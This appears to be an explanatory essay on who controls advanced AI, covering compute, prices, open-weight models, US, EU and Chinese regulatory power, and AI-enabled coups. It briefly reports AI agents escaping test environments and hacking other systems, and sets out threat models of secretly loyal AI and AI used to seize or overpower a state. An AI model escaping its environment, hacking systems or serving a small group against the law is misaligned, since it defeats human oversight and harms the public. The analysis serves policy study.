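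Training a model at separate sites doesn't necessarily spread control, because one company may own them all. If Google trained a model in ten cities, Google would still control it. Control would spread only if several universities or small states pooled their computers and agreed on how to use the resulting model. Training at separate sites could also weaken outside control, because ten ordinary buildings are much easier to hide than one enormous one. Cottier and Bye could measure Horinger from space only because its cooling equipment was so conspicuous.

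Policy also affects size, sometimes in ways its supporters don't intend. In *Madness and mayhem*, Azhar (2026) expects the Democrats to make data centres more expensive after their victory in the American midterms, and thinks this will favour the biggest cloud companies. If a rule added $1 billion to the cost of a site, Amazon could absorb it, but a smaller competitor might go bankrupt.

### Falling prices

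Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

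The price of a new capability falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the decline, 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline. Many cheap models learn from larger ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. But even a 5-fold annual fall would cut the price of a $1,000 job to $8 in three years.

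Cheaper AI spreads the use of AI much more than control over it. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the frontier companies are cutting the price of a given capability, which makes open competitors less of a threat to them. A shopkeeper who pays OpenAI 1/700 of the old price is still a customer of OpenAI, which can change the rules or close the account.

Lower prices also help people with a lot of computers at least as much as they help people with few. OpenAI had about 21 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as Horinger has now, so if both could run the same model, OpenAI could run about 21 times as many copies. If the model then cost one-thirteenth as much to run, both could run 13 times as many copies, leaving the ratio unchanged. That ratio matters little to someone who needs one good translator, but a lot to someone who wants to run more AI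 workers than a rival.

### Published models

Open-weight models spread control as well as use, because a developer can't withdraw a model once it has published it. People can run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards. How much control such models spread depends mainly on how far they trail the best models that companies keep private.

| What the comparison measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
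|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index. The mid-2026 cyber figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier private models, and found a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The October cyber figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for the later GLM-5.3. The two cyber estimates used different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap has started to grow again.

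People don't always need a data centre to run these models. The best open models that fit on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Larger open models can also be cheap to rent. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

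The supply of new open models depends on policy and on the decisions of rather few people. The strongest open models in these comparisons came from Chinese companies, which could decide to sell their next models instead of publishing them, or be told to by the Chinese government. If they stopped publishing, everyone would keep the models already released, but the gap between open and closed models would grow by one month for each month that passed.

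### Learning from a competitor's model

A developer that is behind can catch up partly by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a medium-sized model trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its large R1 model could solve 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved only 47%.

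Distillation works because a stronger model's answers contain much of what its developer paid to discover, so a company can't easily sell the answers and keep the whole advantage. It can ban copying in its contracts, block suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but a determined competitor can open new accounts. The copy may be less reliable on unfamiliar work, though, and nobody outside the company can distil a model it doesn't sell.

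Copying, the movement of staff and similar access to chips probably help keep the leading developers close together. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points on a chess-style rating based on which of two answers people preferred. Under the usual formula, people would choose the top company's answer over the fourth's about 53% of the time. But most people ask fairly ordinary questions, so the rating may miss larger differences on hard research problems. China is somewhat further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

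### Models that companies keep to themselves

These gaps are between released models, so they may understate a company's lead. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a competitor whose releases trail by four months is seven months behind the developer's best model. In November 2026, Linford reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Some outsiders evidently had access to that model, but Anthropic chose them.

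Nothing about the technology requires a company to withhold a model, and a company with $895 billion of commitments has good reason to sell access to its models. But a chip can't serve customers and do research at the same time, and OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. If a model became valuable enough as a researcher, a company might earn more in the long run by keeping it for its own use, as long as its investors were willing to wait.

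In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) proposes that governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would let competitors use it and learn from it. The rule would also put dangerous models on the market sooner, and Cotra notes that someone independent would have to check that companies complied. Another option is to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra warns that a closer race leaves them less time to make their models safe.

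### What is a three-month lead worth?

Cotra's main worry is that a small lead could matter much more once AI does most AI research. The top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If research speeds up enormously, a lead of the same few months could mean a much more capable model.

If capability doubles every T months and one developer is L months ahead, its model is better by a factor of:

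2^(L/T)

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 5 |
| 1 month | 8 | 128 |

With a doubling time of one year, a three-month lead is a 19% advantage, which a competitor might make up for with more computers or a better product. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead is an eightfold advantage. The seven-month column corresponds to China's average lag behind the United States.

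The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study that measured AI models' hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks they could complete. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, so the best private models could handle tasks about twice as long as open models could. At the older pace, the same delay would have meant tasks only 1.5 times as long.

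The study also found that a model could do much more if it was allowed to work for longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours, and 10.5 hours when its text budget was five times as large. If weaker models gain as much, someone could more than make up for having a model half as good by giving it five times the text budget. A lead is therefore most useful to a developer that also has more chips.

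The eightfold advantage matters politically only if fast progress lasts. Suppose the leader's capability doubles monthly for two months and then returns to doubling once a year, and a competitor follows the same path three months behind. The leader's capability rises from 1.19 times the competitor's to just over 4 times, but is back to 1.19 times five months after the fast progress began. The leader would have only a few months to do something the competitor couldn't later reverse.

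It would also have to turn better software into power over other people within those months, and much of that work is physical. Horinger's buildings took about two years on average to go from a shell to full operation. A company whose AI designed a better chip or drone in an afternoon would still need a factory to make it. Software attacks, financial trading and persuasion don't require construction, so a short lead is more dangerous in those areas. Whether a company or small group could use such a lead against a state also depends on who controls the army and the data centres.

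Recent evidence suggests faster progress, but not monthly doubling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, though their models could improve much more slowly. Linford reports that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled. If that shortened the doubling time from 12 months to 6, a three-month lead would put a developer ahead by a factor of 1.41 instead of 1.19.

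Epoch AI's index suggests something similar. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. In the first months of 2026, open models trailed by an average of 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Yet they were only four months behind, perhaps because the private models had just improved unusually fast. If so, measuring the gap in months already understated it.

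Researchers' need for chips to test ideas may slow the acceleration. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. AI researchers could find ways to learn more from each experiment, which might allow much faster progress for a while, though nobody knows for how long.

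### When is last year's model good enough?

Cheap access to last year's best model lets people do much more than they could before, but their power often depends on what their opponents have. Autocrats who imported weapons decades out of date could still put down protests because the protesters had nothing better. In the same way, a dissident with a 2025 model may be worse off than before if the police have a 2026 one. An opponent's better model also matters when two companies bid for a contract or two armies look for weaknesses in each other's networks.

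An older model is enough for tasks that don't get harder when an opponent gets a better one. If an opposition party uses an older model to find a hidden payment in a 2,000-page budget, the government can't hide the payment again by buying a better model. It could publish a thousand misleading analyses, and some voters might not know which to believe, but a journalist with access to the original page can still confirm the payment.

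AI's effect on cyber defence is harder to judge. Software has a limited number of flaws at any one time, so if a cheap model can find and fix most of them, a stronger model has fewer left to exploit. But the fixes have to reach users in time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the open model GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on six versions of the browser before users received them, at about $1,000 a version. An attacker with an older model could therefore defeat a well-funded defender who is slow to deliver fixes.

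A lead over open models gives defenders time only if they have early access to the stronger model, which AISI considers one reason to measure the gap. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Critics of open models reply that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as criminal gangs, which can change tactics in a week. The damage to the public seems limited so far. Epoch AI reports that polls in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

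An older open model can also improve someone's bargaining position, even if they never use it. Suppose a ministry gets $100 million a year of value from the best private model. An open model would give it $80 million of value and cost $10 million to run, for a net value of $70 million. The private supplier can charge at most $30 million before the ministry does better by switching. Without the open model, the supplier could charge up to $100 million, or ask for something other than money, such as a change in the law.

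This protection weakens as the gap between the private and open models grows. If next year's private model is worth $200 million to the ministry and the open one is still worth $80 million, the supplier can charge up to $130 million. The ministry also needs somewhere to run the open model, so it has no real alternative if the supplier owns the only data centre it can use.

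## Who has held authority over AI in the United States, China and Europe?

Unlike other customers, a government that dislikes its AI supplier's terms can change the law or order the supplier to stop selling. The United States, the European Union and China have all claimed some authority of this kind. All three use broadly similar AI systems, although Europe mostly uses American models, so comparing the three governments is a rough test of what different states do with the same technology.

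A state may be able to stop a model's release, demand access to the model, set rules for its use, or overrule the developer about what the model will do. It can have some of these powers without the others. In 2026 the American government stopped one company's release within hours, but it could not make that company drop its limits on military use.

### Stopping a release in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted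 partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences. A compulsory system would need a statute, and Just Security expected the courts to block one that lacked it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export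 controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic complied, though it thought the government was wrong. It understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the flaws the model had found minor and thought other public models could find them too. On 1 July, Fortune (2026) reported that access was back, after what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

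A regulator gave an order that a leading developer opposed, and the developer obeyed. This is close to the best possible evidence that control over AI is still open to change. But the order only decided who could use the models. The government gained no say over whose instructions Fable follows if Lutnick's "alignment" meant closing a security hole, but it gained a great deal if he meant more than that.

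Anthropic also had little chance of a quick appeal. The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules that let companies challenge a federal agency in court. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

After that, the government could get its way by asking. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that the company didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch by 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls now makes the system voluntary in name only. Under this system, a president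 could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

That example is hypothetical, and the Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump. It also concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. But the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also worries that officials who stand between a company and its revenue can extract concessions from it. Secrecy makes both warnings harder to dismiss, because a developer that can't see the rules can't tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but still had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing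 for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The government has much less power over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Commerce could shut Fable down with a letter because Anthropic ran it on computers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the federal government little legal room to regulate such models.

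### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over who sets the rules for military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

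Both sides had reasonable fears. If a company can veto lawful military operations, a few unelected executives share command of the armed forces. But few laws restrict AI surveillance, so "all lawful purposes" could include uses that most citizens would reject.

The talks failed. In February 2026 officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic remove its limits. It is unclear whether that law can force a company to retrain a model or change its terms. In the end Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

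The government relied on two statutes, one that covers only the Defense Department and one that reaches further, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts (Breaking Defense, 2026). In March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the ban. According to the legal publisher Chambers, Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and ignored safeguards that Congress had written into the law. Lin wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Within hours of the ruling, a senior Pentagon official posted that the designation was still in full force.

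In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, finding that the department had enough grounds to treat Claude as a security risk. The courts could overrule the executive, but doing so took months and the two courts disagreed.

The government punished Anthropic without getting what it had asked for, and got another supplier instead. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. A developer that refuses alone can be punished and replaced, much like a conscript who refuses alone. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, build its own models or test its legal power to compel the developers.

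### The September commitments

On 29 September the White House tried a much softer approach. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and create a committee of their own directors to read the reports. They also promised to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had recently done.

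Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority will receive the audits. This matters most where one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee his work.

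The companies also influence the government. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund aligned with Trump. It is hard to say how much influence such gifts buy, but they make it less clear who is supervising whom.

Johansen and Kruck (2025) offer an explanation for this back and forth in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. A state that relies on private experts wants them to be competent and obedient, but tight control makes them less useful. Fast technical change pushes officials towards light rules, because only the companies know how to do the work, while rivalry with other states pushes officials to take charge. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect strict, enforceable rules, but they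 don't expect any arrangement to last, because each one leaves officials dissatisfied. They tested this on American policy towards autonomous weapons.

The events of 2026 fit the theory only partly. Both pressures were strong, yet within four months the government used both a compulsory order and a pact with no penalties. The theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts repeated reform and further reform is consistent with it. Still, it gives good reason not to treat American policy in any one month as the American model.

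Other American authorities can act without the president. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A legal advocacy group is suing OpenAI in a California court because the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress could settle most of these questions with a law, but it has not agreed on one.

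### The European Union

The EU wrote its powers into law before using them. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to document their general-purpose models, but they don't need permission to release them. Developers of models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

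Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The company could appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel or change the fine.

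The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, because agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission has less authority over models that companies keep for themselves, where a developer's lead may be largest. The Act also excludes military uses and national security, so a dispute in France like the Pentagon's with Anthropic would fall under French law.

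Europe's larger weakness is that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. The Commission can keep an American model off the European market, but it can't keep one available there if Washington objects. At the start of June, according to PPC Land, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the American directive barred all foreign nationals, which on its face included the Commission's officials.

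### China

China requires approval before release only for some uses of AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services for the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, providers had done so for 302 services. The regulator can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms.

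China's rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers test their models for this. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. No American or European law gives officials comparable control over what a chatbot tells people about their rulers.

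Companies have some influence over these rules. A draft of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. It also exempts companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators leave technology firms alone for years and then crack down abruptly. For example, in 2021 regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores days after the company listed its shares in New York. Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion the following year.

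The Chinese state also decides which chips companies can use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that the government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Both orders made it harder for Chinese developers to compete, at least for a while, which suggests that the leadership will accept a slower industry to make it less dependent on the United States.

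Chinese developers have few ways to resist an official order. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the Communist Party supervises the courts. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not have counted on an independent judge to suspend the ban.

But Beijing has less control over a model's answers once the model is available abroad. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and within a month the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided. To offer the retrained version to the public in China, a company would still have had to register it.

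### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI can strengthen those already in power comes from earlier AI systems. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied how Chinese local governments bought facial recognition. They combined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest that an automated database had extracted from news reports.

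Local governments in China bought more facial recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest. Places that expect unrest buy more of these systems, which would make the systems look ineffective even if they reduced protest. To test whether they worked, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how much people protest and which police can't control. Weather that usually encouraged protest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

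The companies gained too, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including products for private customers. Beraja and colleagues concluded that autocracy and AI may reinforce each other, because rulers get better control and developers get money and data. They later found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition technology from China.

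The weather comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of facial recognition, because a city that bought many cameras may also have hired more police or paid off more angry residents. The count of unrest comes from news reports, so a government that got better at suppressing news would appear to have suppressed protest. The study also covers local unrest rather than threats to the national leadership. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras. The police traced many of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

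Surveillance may also change what rulers do for people who do not oppose them. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) studied an earlier Chinese programme of digital surveillance and found that local governments covered by the programme spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. One would expect this if rulers who can identify their opponents have less need to please everyone else.

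These studies support the limited claim that AI makes an existing ruler harder to challenge. They don't show that facial recognition produces autocracy, since the Communist Party had ruled China for more than sixty years before the first of these contracts. European police can buy much the same software, but a court can ask them what they used it for. The EU's AI Act also forbids them to use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

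### How much can three cases show?

| Power | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a release | Commerce Department, through export controls | Commission, under the AI Act | Internet regulator, by refusing registration |
| Demand access to a model | No general federal power; voluntary under the June order | Commission, under the AI Act | Internet regulator, under the Interim Measures |
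| Set rules for use | Agencies through contracts, states through their own laws | EU law, with military uses left to member states | Internet regulator and other ministries |
| Overrule the developer about what a model does | Disputed in the Pentagon case | Commission, to reduce systemic risk | The state, including over political content |
| Overrule the government | Courts and Congress | Court of Justice | No independent body |

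All three governments can stop a developer from selling a model in their territory, probably because few states would leave a technology this useful for hacking and war entirely to private companies. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies have already become more powerful than the state, as is the fact that the world's most valuable developers took instructions from a government department in 2026.

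The United States, China and Europe differ most in who can overrule the government. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one court, and a European company can appeal to judges whom the Commission does not appoint. If AI alone determined who held authority, places with such similar models should not differ this much. But nearly all of the difference is older than the models. China already had a ruling party above the courts, and the United States already had judges who could rule against a president. The comparison therefore shows that AI has not yet erased these differences, but it does not show that AI can't.

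American AI policy has also changed over time, by almost as much as it differs from Europe's. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, then in June 2026 signed one that, according to PPC Land, closely resembles part of Biden's. American policy looked hands-off compared with Europe's in May 2026, but that description was wrong by the middle of June.

We can learn little from a few years about whether an institutional difference will last, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose we start out thinking the difference is equally likely to be lasting, with a 1% chance of disappearing each year, or fragile, with a 20% chance. The table shows how much we should change our minds if the difference survives.

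| Time the difference has survived | Chance of this if it is lasting | Chance of this if it is fragile | Revised chance that it is lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 99.7% | 93% | 52% |
| 3 years | 97% | 51% | 65% |
| 20 years | 82% | 1% | 99% |

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, so we can learn almost nothing from the fact that it still has them. We can learn slightly more from the fact that China's registration rules have lasted a little over three years.

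Even twenty years would be less reassuring than the last row suggests, because the calculation assumes a constant yearly risk. That risk could rise sharply if AI systems replaced many of the officials and soldiers governments still rely on. For example, a court's ruling against the Pentagon has an effect only because the people who work there generally obey courts.

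## Could a small group use AI to take power without wide support?

Judges, presidents and generals depend on other people to carry out their decisions. If AI systems did most of that work, a small group that controlled the systems might be able to take over a state without persuading anyone else. The AI would have to be very capable, and it would also have to obey the group rather than the law. People decide whom AI systems obey when they design, buy and regulate them.

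Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in detail how a small group could use AI to take power without wide support. Their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April by the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and other skills that help people seize power. They expect the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

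Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone, or a few insiders could get exclusive access to the most capable systems. Some systems might also be loyal to a person or group without their users knowing.

### Why coups have needed so many people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers use troops to replace the government, from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on his own power. Mature democracies have been very good at avoiding military coups but less good at avoiding executive ones. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

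A military coup doesn't need the support of most of the army. Davidson relies here on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers dread fighting one another and so back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. A tenth of the army can prevail if the rest wrongly believe that everyone else has accepted the new government.

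Even so, the plotters need a great many people not to resist, and then to go back to work. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many of the soldiers moved slowly and protesters got in their way. Within three hours, 190 legislators had got inside and voted to end it.

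A plot is also harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with 10 members then has about a 90% chance of staying secret, one with 100 about 37%, and one with 1,000 almost none. If AI did the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, the chance would return to about 90%, as long as the AI didn't expose the plot.

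### What each step depends on

The argument that AI could let a small group take over a state has five steps, and only one of them is mainly about what AI can do.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AI can do the work of the officials and soldiers a ruler needs | Capability |
| Governments adopt it before they know how to control it | Competition and the speed of progress |
| The law lets one person command it | Law |
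| It obeys that person even when an order is illegal | Design |
| Nobody else has AI good enough to resist | The speed of progress, and decisions about access |

AI may be able to do government office work before it can do soldiers' work. Davidson and colleagues point out that loyal AI in government could increase surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents even if the army never used it. Davidson told AXRP that AI could also free would-be autocrats from having to find an ideology or justification that their human supporters can accept. An executive coup is therefore possible with less advanced technology than an automated military coup, which needs reliable armed machines and factories to build them.

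A government might adopt such systems in a hurry because an army that refused autonomous weapons could lose to one that used them. Generals might therefore accept machines that nobody had tested properly. But robots that would refuse to arrest their own country's judges would be no weaker against a foreign enemy, so competition gives states little reason to build weapons that serve one person.

The law currently offers little protection, at least in the United States. Davidson thinks it might be legal there to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse clearly illegal orders, so replacing them with such robots would remove a safeguard. Congress could require robots to refuse clearly illegal orders too, but it would have to act before a president had enough robots to ignore Congress.

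The time Congress would have to act depends on how fast AI progresses. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries will automatically work at the speed of AI. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law has plenty of time if replacing soldiers takes fifteen years, but it will be too late if replacing them takes eighteen months, even if nearly everyone agrees about the danger.

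A plotter's AI is also less useful if the legislature, the courts and the press have AI that is nearly as good. Fast progress could give one developer a huge lead, but a company can also create exclusive access by restricting who uses its AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of its next system, and eventually start to use it for their own purposes. The company could have prevented this by letting more people use the system, or at least see what the group was doing with it.

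### Whose orders would the machines follow?

AI that can replace soldiers does not have to obey whoever deploys it. Suppose an army buys 10,000 identical robots. It could set them to obey the president in everything, to refuse any order to use force against the legislature or the courts, or to act inside the country only if a judge and the defence minister both approve. The robots would fight a foreign army equally well in all three cases, but the president could use them to close the legislature only if they obeyed him in everything or if he could change their settings.

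When soldiers receive an illegal order, a few will usually refuse or warn somebody. Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so if the model accepts the order, probably every copy will. If it reliably refuses, they will all refuse, and no officer can bribe them or threaten their families. AI could therefore make coups much easier or much harder than they are now, depending on how its developers train it and who can retrain it.

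Military AI that stands aside when the law is unclear may not be safe, even if that is meant as a precaution, because its inaction can help a coup succeed. Davidson's interviewer suggested that a coup would be harder if different AI systems had different loyalties. Davidson replied that 10% of them might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designers who want the AI to act would have to decide which institutions it should defend, and few armies will want machines that choose between rival governments.

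Plotters would also have to trust the AI. 80,000 Hours notes that a leader who suspects the AI has its own goals may hesitate to use it in a coup, because it could turn on him. Most people want AI to do what its operators intend, but research that achieves this would also remove the leader's worry.

A good design for an AI that controls an army offers no protection if somebody can replace that design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political subversion, dishonest insiders and cyberattacks among the ways people could take over such an AI.

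### Could a company overpower its government?

In June 2026 Cotra argued that the leading AI company might become as powerful as the state it operates in. She noted that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for example to repair software before attackers exploit its flaws. If automated research then put one company far ahead of everyone else, only that company's AI (Claude, in Cotra's example) would be good enough to protect people from itself.

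The company could sell this AI to the police and the armed forces. If it had trained the AI to obey the chief executive, Cotra thinks the government would be no better off than if foreign double agents ran it. Or the company could keep the AI for itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened even the American military. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive has imagined something similar, with one company strong enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs" (their AI chips).

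Besides the rule that companies sell any model they use internally, Cotra proposes that they train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Internal controls would stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do something different. An outside body would have to check compliance with this rule too.

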